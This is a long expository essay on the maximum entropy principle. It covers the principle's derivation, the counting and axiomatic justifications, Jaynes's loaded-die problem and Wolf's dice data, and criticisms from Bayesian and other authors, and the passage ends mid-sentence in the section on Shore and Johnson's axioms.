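# The maximum entropy principle: its justification, its use in social science, and the tests of its predictions

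## What the principle says and how it is applied

The maximum entropy principle (MaxEnt) is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when the known facts fit more than one. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in 1957, at first to give a new foundation to statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the bulk behaviour of matter from its molecules. Ecologists, economists and researchers who study behaviour in games have since applied it in their own fields.

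The known facts are usually averages, which many different distributions can fit. Suppose a town has 700 households and 400 cars, and no household owns more than two. There might be 300 households with no car and 400 with one, or 500 with none and 200 with two. If t is the share of households with two cars, the share with one is 4/7 − 2t and the share with none is 3/7 + t, and any t from 0 to 2/7 fits the totals. Choosing a single distribution therefore requires a further rule, and Jaynes's rule was to take the one with the highest entropy among all those that fit.

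### Entropy and the least biased choice

Entropy, in the sense the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the word in 1948, measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, natural logarithms in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats). A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, since each side contributes ½ × 1. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152 and tails 0.1 × 3.322, which makes 0.47 bits. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

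In the town, the split with 300 households owning no car and 400 owning one has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and the split with 500 owning no car and 200 owning two has 0.86 bits. The split with the highest entropy, 1.38 bits, has 400 households owning no car, 200 owning one and 100 owning two.

Jaynes called the highest-entropy distribution the least biased because he thought that choosing a more concentrated one adds an assumption the evidence doesn't support. Choosing the first split, for example, means assuming that nobody has two cars, which the totals give no reason to believe. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, wrote that the MaxEnt distribution gives "free rein to all possible variability" that the constraints allow. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, describes it as maximally non-committal about whatever the evidence leaves open.

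The maximum entropy principle is less modest than it sounds, because it still produces a definite figure, such as one household in seven with two cars, which fits the known totals no better than one in eight. The chosen distribution is the least biased only if entropy is the right measure of how much a distribution adds to the facts. That needs its own argument, either from counting outcomes or from axioms.

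Jaynes wanted the rule to be objective, so that two people with the same prior information would assign the same probabilities. He rejected the statistician Leonard Savage's view that they could reasonably differ. This demand for objectivity limits the rule to what Jaynes called testable information, which means facts precise enough to determine whether any proposed distribution agrees with them. An average is testable, but the news that a shrewd colleague was pleased by some suggestion is not, however relevant it might be.

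### From averages to a distribution

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and suppose we know the averages F₁, …, Fₘ of m quantities f₁(x), …, fₘ(x). Each known average is a constraint on the probabilities, Σᵢ pᵢ fₖ(xᵢ) = Fₖ. The probabilities must also add up to 1. In practice the averages usually come from data, and the constraint rule, which sets each expected value equal to the observed average, needs its own defence.

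Lagrange's method turns this into an ordinary maximisation. One multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, its multiplier, and adds the result to the entropy:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ + λ₀(Σᵢ pᵢ − 1) + Σₖ λₖ(Σᵢ pᵢ fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ)

Now one can treat the probabilities as free. Using natural logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + λ₀ + Σₖ λₖ fₖ(xᵢ) = 0

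Moving log pᵢ to the other side and taking exponentials gives

pᵢ = exp(λ₀ − 1) × exp(Σₖ λₖ fₖ(xᵢ))

The first factor is the same for every outcome, so it serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1. With Z for the sum of the second factor over all outcomes,

pᵢ = exp(Σₖ λₖ fₖ(xᵢ)) / Z

Solving ∂ log Z / ∂λₖ = Fₖ for each k, usually on a computer, gives the multipliers, because the derivative of log Z with respect to λₖ is the average of fₖ under this distribution.

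The town example has one constraint and can be solved by hand. The probabilities of zero, one and two cars are in the proportion 1 : y : y², where y = exp(λ). The average number of cars must be 4/7, so (y + 2y²)/(1 + y + y²) = 4/7, which reduces to 10y² + 3y − 4 = 0. The positive root is y = ½. Each extra car therefore halves the probability, and the 700 households divide in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1, with 400 having no car, 200 having one and 100 having two.

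A zero derivative does not prove that this is the maximum. *From Physics to Statistics* (Strimmer, 2026) gives a short proof that avoids constrained optimisation. Suppose q is any other distribution that satisfies the same constraints. Since log pᵢ is a weighted sum of the constrained quantities minus log Z, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ depends on q only through the averages of those quantities. These averages are the same for q and p, so the sum equals H(p). By Gibbs' inequality, which follows from log u ≤ u − 1, the sum is also at least H(q), with equality only when q and p are identical. Since q differs from p, H(p) is greater than H(q).

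Distributions of this form make up the exponential family. One is the normal distribution, which results from constraining the mean and variance. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, gives the same Lagrange derivation but counts the result against the principle. He argues that a general method of inference should not be limited to exponential families when many distributions met in practice lie outside them. One can get around this limit by constraining the average of a less obvious function. Fixing the average of log x, for instance, yields a power law. Shalizi points out that one can get any density f by claiming to constrain the average of log f, though generally not the right family of distributions around it. A good fit is also not a successful prediction if the modeller chose the constraint after seeing the shape of the data.

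### Three results

If no averages are known, the only multiplier is λ₀, and MaxEnt gives each of the n outcomes probability 1/n, so the entropy is log n. MaxEnt thus includes as a special case the old principle of insufficient reason, by which people treat possibilities as equally likely if they know of no reason to favour one.

**A fixed mean on the positive numbers.** For a quantity x that can take any positive value and has mean μ, the density is exp(λx)/Z. The multiplier λ has to be negative or the total would be infinite. Then Z = −1/λ, the derivative of log Z is also −1/λ, and setting that equal to μ gives the exponential distribution:

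p(x) = (1/μ) exp(−x/μ)

The mean μ determines the whole exponential distribution, so the prediction is easy to test. Whatever μ is, about 63% of cases should fall below it, 13.5% above twice the mean and 5% above three times the mean.

When the only constraints on a two-way table are its marginal frequencies, meaning the share of cases in each row and in each column, there is one multiplier αᵢ for each row and one βⱼ for each column. The maximum entropy distribution is then pᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) exp(βⱼ)/Z, so each cell is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The only such table with row shares rᵢ and column shares cⱼ is pᵢⱼ = rᵢcⱼ, which means the two variables are independent.

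If 60% of a café's customers order coffee, 70% order cake and a share a order both, then 0.6 − a order only coffee, 0.7 − a order only cake and a − 0.3 order neither. Entropy is highest where its derivative is zero, which is when (0.6 − a)(0.7 − a) = a(a − 0.3). The a² terms cancel, leaving a = 0.42, or 0.6 × 0.7. If the till records showed that 50% order both, the estimate of 42% would be too low.

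| Order | Maximum entropy | Till records |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and cake | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Coffee only | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Cake only | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.852 | 1.761 |

The coffee orders alone have an entropy of 0.971 bits and the cake orders alone 0.881, which add up to the 1.852 in the middle column. The entropy of the records is 0.091 bits lower. This difference is the mutual information, which is the entropy two variables would have if independent, minus their joint entropy. Computing it cell by cell as Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / rᵢcⱼ) also gives 0.126 − 0.085 − 0.097 + 0.147 = 0.091.

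Van Drie (2026), in *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation Part I*, uses this identity to restate Jaynes's rule. When the marginal frequencies are fixed, maximising entropy is the same as minimising correlation. Jaynes had made much the same point about repeated trials, arguing that someone with no information about correlations should not assume any, because doing so would narrow the range of results that the data permit. If the café owner has such information, it becomes another constraint. Fixing the share who order both at 50% reproduces the whole right-hand column, because that share and the two marginal frequencies determine every cell of a 2×2 table.

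When a researcher takes the marginal frequencies from the data and reports that the joint distribution is close to maximum entropy, the finding is only that the two variables are close to independent, because the marginal frequencies match automatically. A distribution with nearly maximum entropy can still differ noticeably from the MaxEnt prediction. The café's entropy is 95% of the maximum, but half the customers order both items, where MaxEnt predicts 42%. A sample of only a hundred customers in these proportions would be enough to reject independence, since the usual likelihood-ratio statistic (twice the sample size times the mutual information in nats) would be 12.7, against a 5% threshold of 3.84.

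### Relative entropy and the reference measure

This approach starts by treating the possibilities as equally likely, which depends on a choice about how to divide them. Someone who knows only that households own zero, one or two cars will give "no car" a probability of one third, but will give it one half if they sort the same households into those with a car and those without.

The trouble is unavoidable with continuous quantities. The obvious formula, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, depends on the units. As Van Drie notes, rescaling the variables shifts the value by a constant, and a suitable choice of units will make it negative. A constant shift does not move the maximum, but a nonlinear change of variable does. For example, if a square's side is somewhere between 0 and 2 metres, maximising the formula over the side makes all lengths equally likely, so the chance that the side is under 1 metre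 is ½. Maximising it over the area, which lies between 0 and 4 square metres, makes all areas equally likely, so the chance that the area is under 1 square metre, which is the same event, is ¼.

Jaynes went back to the discrete formula, let the points crowd together, and found that the limit contains an extra function:

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

Here m(x) is the reference measure, which gives the weights of the possibilities before any constraints are applied. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio and the entropy do not change. The solution keeps its exponential form but is now multiplied by m(x): p(x) = m(x) exp(Σₖ λₖ fₖ(x))/Z.

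Reversing the sign of this expression gives relative entropy, which in the discrete case is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ). It measures how far p departs from m. When m is a probability distribution, relative entropy is zero if p and m are the same and positive otherwise. For equal weights on n outcomes it equals log n − H, so minimising relative entropy gives the same distribution as maximising entropy. Minimising relative entropy is also the natural generalisation of MaxEnt to unequal weights. Mutual information is the relative entropy of a joint distribution from the product of its marginals.

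MaxEnt does not determine the reference measure m. With no constraints, p is proportional to m, so m has to describe complete ignorance. Jaynes admitted that the lack of a general way to choose such an m was the principle's unsolved shortcoming. His remedy was to use symmetry. If a change of units leaves a problem the same for someone who knows nothing about its scale, it should leave m the same too. For an unknown scale σ, m must then be proportional to 1/σ. Where a problem has too few symmetries, this method determines m only in part.

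The choice of starting weights can change the predictions a good deal. Suppose visits to a clinic last an hour on average. If we treat the length of a visit as a single positive number with uniform weights, the principle gives an exponential distribution, in which 13.5% of visits last over two hours. But a visit consists of a wait and a consultation, so we could instead put uniform weights on pairs of durations. Long visits then get more starting weight, because there are more ways to divide them, and the density of the total length x becomes proportional to x exp(−2x/μ), where μ is the average. With the same rule and the same average, 9.2% of visits now last over two hours.

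### A norm and an empirical claim

People who say that a distribution maximises entropy may mean either of two things, and one can accept either claim and reject the other. The first is a norm for reasoning from limited information, that one should adopt this distribution when given only certain facts. Jaynes (1996), in *Probability Theory*, defined his whole subject as "the optimal processing of incomplete information", and in 1957 he held that maximum entropy results were the best estimates available whether or not experiment agreed with them. The second is an empirical claim, that the actual distributions of incomes, species counts or players' choices have maximum entropy subject to a few constraints.

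The maximum entropy principle does not guarantee a useful prediction. Jaynes gave the example of an impurity atom that may sit at any of a row of sites in a crystal, where x is its position and X-ray experiments have put the average of cos(kx) at 0.3. The MaxEnt estimate of sin²(kx) is then 0.48, barely different from the 0.50 one would estimate with no data, and its standard deviation of 0.35 means it is unreliable. If the measured average had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12. In statistical mechanics the corresponding uncertainty is typically about one part in 10¹², because the number of molecular arrangements is enormous. Predictions about a few hundred firms or a few dozen players do not have that precision.

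A failed prediction does not refute the principle as a norm of reasoning. Jaynes imagined a Mr. A who knows two averages and a Mr. B who also knows a third. If the third is what Mr. A would have predicted anyway, its multiplier is zero and the two men agree. Otherwise Mr. B's distribution has lower entropy, and observations will contradict Mr. A's predictions even though he reasoned correctly from what he knew. Jaynes thought this had happened in physics. Around 1900, the distribution that J. Willard Gibbs had derived from a fixed average energy gave wrong heat capacities, and real systems turned out to have less entropy than calculated. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, as quantum theory holds. Jaynes concluded that the principle is most useful where its predictions fail.

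A critic of the norm has to show that it is bad advice. It would be bad advice if people with the same information could get different answers from it, which is the worry about reference measures, or if it conflicted with a better-founded rule such as Bayesian conditioning. Shalizi also objects that a physicist studying a gas sees only a few bulk quantities, whereas a statistician normally has every individual observation. If statisticians use all the observations as constraints, MaxEnt simply returns the observed frequencies. If they keep only a few averages, they assume that nothing else in the data matters, which no principle of logic requires. This objection looks right to the extent that the full data are available, but it doesn't apply where only totals survive.

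Data can refute the empirical claim only if its supporters name the constraints in advance. Jaynes argued only that if the calculation includes every constraint operating in a repeated experiment, the MaxEnt distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely one to appear, so a supporter who can add constraints afterwards can explain away any failed prediction. The claim also depends on how the system moves among its possible states. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) shows that Shannon's formula comes from counting arrangements of independently sampled items, and that systems with strong correlations or a memory of their own past can call for other formulas. Economies and ecosystems plausibly have both features, so the assumption of independence needs evidence in each case.

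A good fit is not conclusive. Korbel stresses that the same distribution can arise from different entropies, constraints or dynamics, so an exponential curve in a set of incomes does not show that entropy maximisation produced it. A stronger test would be to start a system away from its predicted distribution, hold the constraints fixed, and see whether its entropy rises.

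## The loaded die: justification by counting outcomes

One reason to prefer Shannon's entropy to other measures of spread is that, of all the results that fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy can come about in the greatest number of ways. Jaynes made this counting argument with an imaginary die and then applied it to the recorded rolls of a real one.

### The Brandeis problem

Jaynes posed the problem in lectures at a 1962 summer school, published as *Brandeis Lectures* (1963). Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times and tells us only that the average was 4.5 spots. A fair die would average 3.5. What probability should we give each face on the next throw?

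Very different dice fit the report. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, averages 4.5. So does one that shows a six 70% of the time and a one 30% of the time. MaxEnt makes the probability of face n proportional to yⁿ, where y = exp(λ), and the average fixes y:

(y + 2y² + 3y³ + 4y⁴ + 5y⁵ + 6y⁶) / (y + y² + y³ + y⁴ + y⁵ + y⁶) = 4.5

Multiplying out and cancelling a factor of y leaves

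3y⁵ + y⁴ − y³ − 3y² − 5y − 7 = 0

The only positive root is y = 1.449, so λ = 0.371 and each face is about 45% more probable than the one before it. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, gives Jaynes's solution to five digits:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05435 | 0.07877 | 0.11416 | 0.16545 | 0.23977 | 0.34749 |

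The entropy is 1.614 nats, against 1.792 for a fair die.

### Counting the sequences

Suppose there were only 20 throws, with 90 spots in all. If N₁ throws showed a one, N₂ a two and so on, the number of different orders in which they could have come is

W = N! / (N₁! N₂! … N₆!)

Ten fours and ten fives total 90 spots and can come in 184,756 orders. One one, two twos, two threes, three fours, five fives and seven sixes also total 90, but they can come in about 168 billion orders, more than any other set of counts with that total. Multiplying Jaynes's probabilities by the 20 throws gives 1.1, 1.6, 2.3, 3.3, 4.8 and 6.9, which round to these counts.

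Entropy enters through Stirling's approximation, log N! ≈ N log N − N. Applying it to each factorial gives

log W ≈ N log N − N − Σ (Nᵢ log Nᵢ − Nᵢ)

The Nᵢ add up to N, so the terms without logarithms cancel, and what remains is

log W ≈ −Σ Nᵢ log(Nᵢ/N) = N H

where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies. At 20 throws the approximation is rough (it gives 32.2 where the true logarithm is 25.8), but at 20,000 throws with frequencies like Jaynes's the error is below 0.1%. Small differences in entropy therefore mean enormous differences in the number of sequences. If one set of frequencies has 0.01 nats more entropy than another, it has roughly 22,000 times as many sequences at 1,000 throws and about 10⁴³ times as many at 10,000.

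*Combinatorial Information Theory* treats this count as the most basic justification of entropy, ahead of information theory and axioms. Shannon's formula is therefore right only where W is the right count, which it may not be for Korbel's correlated systems.

Jaynes wanted a degree of belief about a single throw, and it isn't obvious that the number of possible long sequences should determine it. Graham Wallis suggested to him a version of the argument with no throws, which Jaynes included in *Probability Theory* as "The Wallis Derivation". In it, someone cuts a total probability of 1 into N small, equal pieces and tosses them blindfolded into six boxes, one for each face. If the resulting probabilities don't give an average throw of 4.5, they gather up the pieces and start again. The number of ways of reaching any allocation is again W, so they are most likely to end up with the allocation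 that has the largest W. As the pieces get smaller, this allocation approaches the MaxEnt distribution. Gatterbauer (2025) points out in a university lecture, *cs7840 P3 L15 Maximum Entropy*, that this derivation uses only combinatorics and limits, with no appeal to uncertainty.

The procedure still depends on a uniform reference measure, because the blindfold makes each piece equally likely to land in any box. If some boxes were wider than others, the same procedure would lead us to minimise relative entropy from a distribution proportional to the widths. Wallis's argument explains why we should maximise entropy once we have agreed to treat the faces alike.

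### The concentration theorem

Jaynes found a sharper form of the counting argument by accident. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979, reprinted 1989), he recalled going back to some dice calculations he had rushed into print and finding that the drop in entropy multiplied by the number of throws was in every case half of chi-squared, the usual statistic for comparing observed with expected counts.

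The concentration theorem generalises this to N throws of something with n possible results. It applies to all sequences of results that satisfy m independent constraints, besides the requirement that the frequencies add up to 1. Let ΔH be the amount, in nats, by which the entropy of a sequence's frequencies falls short of the maximum. When N is large, the values of 2NΔH across these sequences follow a chi-squared distribution with n − m − 1 degrees of freedom.

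Rau (2008), in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, derives the chi-squared result in a few steps. The constraints confine the frequencies to a flat region with n − m − 1 dimensions. Near its maximum, entropy falls by an amount ΔH proportional to r², where r is the distance from the maximum in suitable coordinates. The number of sequences at each point is proportional to exp(NH), and so to exp(−N × constant × r²), which is a normal distribution in every direction. The squared distance from the centre of such a distribution follows a chi-squared distribution.

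The Brandeis die has 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and 95% of a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom lies below 9.49. With 1,000 throws, then, 95% of the sequences that average 4.5 have ΔH below 9.49/2000 = 0.0047, which puts their entropy between 1.609 and 1.614 nats. By the same approximation, sixes make up between 32.7% and 36.8% of the throws in about 95% of these sequences.

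A theorem about large N leaves open how large N must be in practice. In *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015) object that earlier proofs were all limits of this kind and required the constraints to hold exactly. An odd number of throws, for instance, can never average exactly 4.5. Oikonomou and Grünwald allow a tolerance on the constraints and calculate how many throws ensure that a chosen share of the sequences lies within a chosen distance of the MaxEnt frequencies. Some concentration is visible even in very small cases. Of the 243 ways to put five balls into three bins, 150 put at least one ball in every bin.

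### Wolf's die

In the mid-nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. Jaynes analysed the white die. The table compares Wolf's counts with the counts expected under three sets of constraints. The figures for the mean alone, and all the expected counts, come from applying the methods above to Wolf's data.

| | Wolf's count | No constraint | Mean only | Mean and 3–4 axis |
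|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,621 | 3,852 |
| 2NΔH | | 271 | 204 | 9.4 |
| 5% threshold | | 11.1 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

The die was not fair. Rau puts the probability that a fair die would depart so far from equal frequencies at around 10⁻⁵⁶. *Wolf's Dice* reaches the same conclusion through a Bayesian comparison of a fair die with one whose six probabilities could be anything. The counts are about 10⁵⁰ times more probable under the second model.

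Wolf's die is the one real die for which we have the full record, and its throws averaged 3.598. The Brandeis recipe, which applies MaxEnt to the mean alone, predicts counts that rise steadily from ones to sixes, but threes and fours came up least often. The predicted number of fours is off by more than 500, and the test statistic for the fit is twenty times the threshold for rejection.

Jaynes took the failure as information about the die and thought of two ways it might be physically imperfect. Hollowing out the spots removes the most ivory from the six face, which shifts the centre of gravity towards the one face. That should make high numbers more common, roughly in proportion to their spots, and a constraint on the mean captures this effect. The other likely fault is in the cutting. A square cross-section is easy to cut, but the last cut may leave the third dimension slightly too long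 or too short. If the die was longest between the three and four faces, those faces would come up less often, and a constraint on the combined share of threes and fours captures that.

With both constraints, the statistic drops from 271 to 9.4, and every predicted count is off by less than 100. Most of the improvement comes from the constraint for the longer axis, which by itself lowers the statistic to 72. By itself, the constraint for the spots lowers it only to 204.

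Whether the final fit passes its test depends on the number of degrees of freedom. Six faces and two constraints leave three, and a value of 9.4 or more then has a probability of 2.5%, so the fit fails at the usual 5% level. Rau reads this as a hint of some further, very small imperfection. Jaynes had originally argued for five degrees of freedom, which would raise the probability to about 9% and let the fit pass, but he later called that argument "hastily concocted". Three looks right, though even that favors the fit, because Jaynes chose the 3–4 axis after seeing the counts, and the best of three possible axes will fit better by luck than one named beforehand.

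### Missing constraints and testability

The die illustrates Jaynes's view that a failed prediction points to a missing constraint. Rau turns this view into a procedure in which the analyst fits the data with the current constraints, tests the fit, and looks for another systematic influence if it fails. The analyst repeats these steps until chance could explain the remaining discrepancy.

The trouble with that procedure is that it always succeeds in the end. The six frequencies must add up to 1, so only five are free, and any five independent constraints would reproduce Wolf's counts perfectly, whatever he had thrown. Grünwald gives the example of a die that shows only fours and fives, each half the time. Adding that fact as a constraint gives the right probabilities at once, but it excludes the vast majority of the sequences that average 4.5, and the concentration theorem would have been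 true but useless for such a die.

MaxEnt by itself therefore makes no prediction that could fail, but a particular list of constraints does if each addition to the list is penalized. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard way of comparing models, adds log N to the misfit for each fitted parameter, which is 9.9 for Wolf's 20,000 throws. Lower scores are better. The fair die scores 271, the mean-only fit 214, and five constraints that reproduce the counts exactly 50. Jaynes's two defects score best, at 29. Shalizi credits Jaynes with seeing the need to test his models but finds his significance tests inconsistent with his Bayesian principles. This comparison answers that complaint because it is more Bayesian and supports the same conclusion as the tests.

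In *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system* (2010), Rau returns to the die and compares several levels of description between the fair die and the full list of frequencies. He argues that if an intermediate level were the most plausible, it would explain the data, whereas the full list only describes them. He adds that statistics can't replace the creative work of thinking up descriptions that make physical sense.

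The defects Jaynes proposed in the die make physical sense, and they can be tested against evidence other than the counts they were chosen to fit. Callipers should show that the die is longer between the three and four faces, and another 20,000 throws should produce the same shortage of threes and fours. Anyone who adds a constraint to rescue a MaxEnt prediction should test it in a similar way, because otherwise the constraint only restates the misfit.

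### From the average to the expected value

The Brandeis problem gives an average over past throws, but MaxEnt needs a fact about the probabilities, namely that the expected number of spots is 4.5. Jaynes used the constraint rule to get from one to the other, and he was open about it. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) quotes Jaynes as solving the problem "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint".

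The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds Jaynes's argument for equating expected values with observed averages unsatisfactory. Other rules for turning data into constraints can make MaxEnt give very different probabilities. Uffink also argues that whether MaxEnt conflicts with Bayesian conditioning depends heavily on which rule one adopts.

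MaxEnt can go badly wrong when the average comes from a single throw. If someone has thrown the die once and the average was 5, the throw was a five. Yet with the expected value set to 5, MaxEnt gives a five a probability of only 25% and a six 48%. These probabilities are false for the throw already made and strange as a forecast of the next, since a lone five is hardly a reason to expect a six. Porta Mana's *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) compares MaxEnt with Bayesian calculations for averages over various numbers of throws. MaxEnt does badly when the throws are few and improves as they increase, but Porta Mana still found its answers unreasonable at twelve throws. He anticipates the reply that the constraints were wrong or insufficient. One can always say that, so it is a poor defence without a way to tell beforehand which constraints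 are right.

Caticha (2012), who defends entropy methods, offers something closer to that in *Entropic Inference*. He concedes that a sample average is not an expected value, and that using one for the other can lead to wrong inferences when the sample is small. He traces many of the method's mistakes and paradoxes to a failure to distinguish four kinds of constraint, which differ in whether we know that a quantity matters to the problem and whether we know its expected value. When we know both, and have left out nothing relevant, the predictions will be reliable. In physics we more often know that a quantity matters, such as energy in a system at a steady temperature, but not its expected value. MaxEnt then supplies the right family of distributions, and we have to estimate the multiplier from data. If we know a quantity's expected value but not whether it matters, MaxEnt gives the best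 guess available, with no guarantee that it is good. If we know neither, there is no constraint and MaxEnt gives the uniform distribution.

When we know that the quantity matters and also have data, Caticha treats the multiplier as an unknown with a prior distribution p(λ). Applying Bayes's rule to n throws with average x̄, the most probable λ satisfies

expected value = x̄ + (1/n) ∂ log p(λ)/∂λ

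The last term shrinks as n grows, so the constraint rule holds in the limit. Suppose we expect the die to be roughly fair, and express this as a normal prior for λ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Ten throws that average 4.5 then give an expected value of 4.03, while a thousand throws with the same average give 4.49.

This seems a good answer to half of Uffink's worry. For a large sample, equating the sample average with the expected value does little harm. Wolf's average, for example, is probably within 0.025 of the expected value. But a large sample doesn't explain why we should constrain the average number of spots. As Caticha says, someone who has the individual throws also knows the average of their squares, their cubes and any other function, and the data alone don't determine which average to constrain. In the Brandeis problem we constrain the mean because it is all we have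 been told. Wolf's die shows why this is risky, because there the mean was the less important of the two quantities.

### A shortcut for large samples

Shalizi accepts the mathematics of counting and thinks it undermines Jaynes's philosophy. His argument uses Sanov's theorem, a result from the theory of large deviations, which studies the probabilities of very unlikely averages. If we draw N independent observations from a distribution P, the probability that their frequencies come out close to some other distribution Q is roughly

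exp(−N D(Q‖P))

where D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy of Q from P. Now suppose P is uniform, and throw away every sample that doesn't have the required average. The probability that a surviving sample has frequencies near Q is roughly exp(−N(H_max − H(Q))), so nearly all the survivors are close to the MaxEnt distribution. MaxEnt works, in Shalizi's view, because it approximates an ordinary calculation of conditional probability in this special case. No new principle of inductive logic is needed, and the shortcut ignores the scatter that a real sample would have.

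The counting argument treats all sequences of throws as equally probable, which is true only if the die is fair. If someone is certain that it is fair and learns that 1,000 throws averaged 4.5, they should give a probability of about 35% that the seventeenth of those throws was a six. This follows from the conditional limit theorem of Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover, which Grünwald's paper strengthens. But they should still give a probability of one sixth that throw 1,001 will be a six, because they think the average was a fluke. In the Brandeis problem, Jaynes asked about the next throw. The earlier throws can inform that prediction only if we allow that the die may be loaded, and the answer then depends on how we expected it to be loaded.

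### When Bayesian answers agree

Jaynes advocated both Bayes's theorem and maximum entropy, but *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) remarks that he did not fully explain how they fit together. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, solved the die problem by Bayesian estimation alone. He calculated both the most probable solution and the probability-weighted average of all solutions. He reported that both differ radically from the MaxEnt answer and are much more probable than it is.

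Van Enk's figures make the disagreement look milder. He supposes that each face has an unknown objective chance of coming up, and spreads belief evenly over all possible sets of six chances. Learning that a very long run averaged 4.5 rules out every set that doesn't give that average and leaves belief evenly spread over the rest. He also tries a third approach, which applies MaxEnt to beliefs about the chances instead of directly to the faces. The standard deviations, in brackets, measure how uncertain each chance remains.

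| Face | Jaynes | Bayesian updating | MaxEnt over chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 (0.050) | 0.068 (0.069) |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 (0.062) | 0.083 (0.083) |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 (0.083) | 0.106 (0.103) |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 (0.125) | 0.145 (0.133) |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 (0.146) | 0.218 (0.176) |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 (0.196) | 0.380 (0.214) |

With uncertainties this large, van Enk sees little point in arguing over whether the probability of a six is 34.7% or 34.2%. But the uncertainty matters to someone betting on two throws. In the Bayesian solution, the probability of two sixes in a row is 0.342² + 0.196², or about 15.5%, because a first six is evidence that the die favours sixes. Squaring Jaynes's figure gives 12.1%. Jaynes conceded that his probabilities describe a single throw and tell us nothing about how often each face will come up.

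A sharper conflict appears when the reported average is 3.5. MaxEnt gives every face a probability of one sixth, as if we had heard nothing. Van Enk's Bayesian updating gives 0.193 each to the three and the four, 0.166 each to the two and the five, and 0.141 each to the one and the six. The report is informative because an average of exactly 3.5 rules out almost every way the die might have been loaded, and a die can favour its middle faces heavily without changing that average. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had based a general objection to MaxEnt on a related conflict in 1971.

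Van Enk finds that his two alternative solutions converge as the number of faces grows without limit, which corresponds to a physical system with a very large number of particles. This helps explain why physicists rarely worry about disputes like this one. The convergence doesn't help with the die, because six faces are too few.

Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, works out what someone would have to believe for Bayesian updating to give Jaynes's answer. He starts from a prior in which the probability of any set of long-run frequencies q is roughly proportional to exp(−L D(q‖r)), where r is the reference distribution and L measures how firmly we expect the frequencies to lie near r. When L is much larger than the number of throws N, the data hardly move the prediction from r, as with the person certain that the die is fair. When L is large but N is much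 larger, the prediction approaches the MaxEnt distribution. Van Enk's even spread of belief corresponds to L = 0, so his answer continues to differ from the MaxEnt one however many throws are made.

Suppose L is 100 and r is uniform. Someone with this opinion thinks, before any throws, that the chance of a six is one sixth, give or take about 0.04. After learning that a million throws averaged 4.5, they should put the chance close to Jaynes's 35%, give or take about 0.03. This starting opinion is reasonable for a factory-made die, and it makes Jaynes's answer reasonable too. Someone who suspected that a cheat had weighted the die to favour one particular face would not have this reason to accept his answer.

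## The uniqueness proof of Shore and Johnson

The counting argument justifies maximising entropy by the number of sequences that produce each distribution. Another defence starts from the demands that any rule for turning information into probabilities should meet, and tries to show that only MaxEnt meets them. Shore and Johnson developed this defence at the US Naval Research Laboratory in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1978) and published it as a journal article in 1980. They claimed that when information comes as expected values, maximising any quantity other than entropy leads to inconsistency, unless that quantity always has its maximum at the same distribution as entropy.

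Earlier defenders of MaxEnt mostly argued from entropy's properties as a measure of uncertainty. Shore and Johnson found this indirect, since someone can agree that entropy measures uncertainty and still ask why we should maximise it. They quote the mathematician Václav Beneš, who justified MaxEnt as "a reasonable and systematic way of throwing up our hands".

### Four requirements

Their axioms all come from one idea, that if we can solve a problem in more than one way, the answers should agree. We write m for the starting distribution, I for the new information, and m ∘ I for the distribution that a rule returns.

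Uniqueness means that m ∘ I is a single distribution. A rule of using as few categories as possible would violate this. For the town with 700 households and 400 cars, it gives two answers, one with no two-car households and one with no one-car households.

Invariance means that the choice of coordinates makes no difference. If Γ is a change of coordinates, then

(Γm) ∘ (ΓI) = Γ(m ∘ I)

Maximising −∫ p log p without a reference measure violates coordinate invariance, which is why we got two different probabilities that the square of unknown size has a side under 1 metre.

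Subset independence concerns separate groups of possibilities. Let S be one group and p|S the distribution within it. If I combines information I_S about what happens within S with separate information about the rest, then

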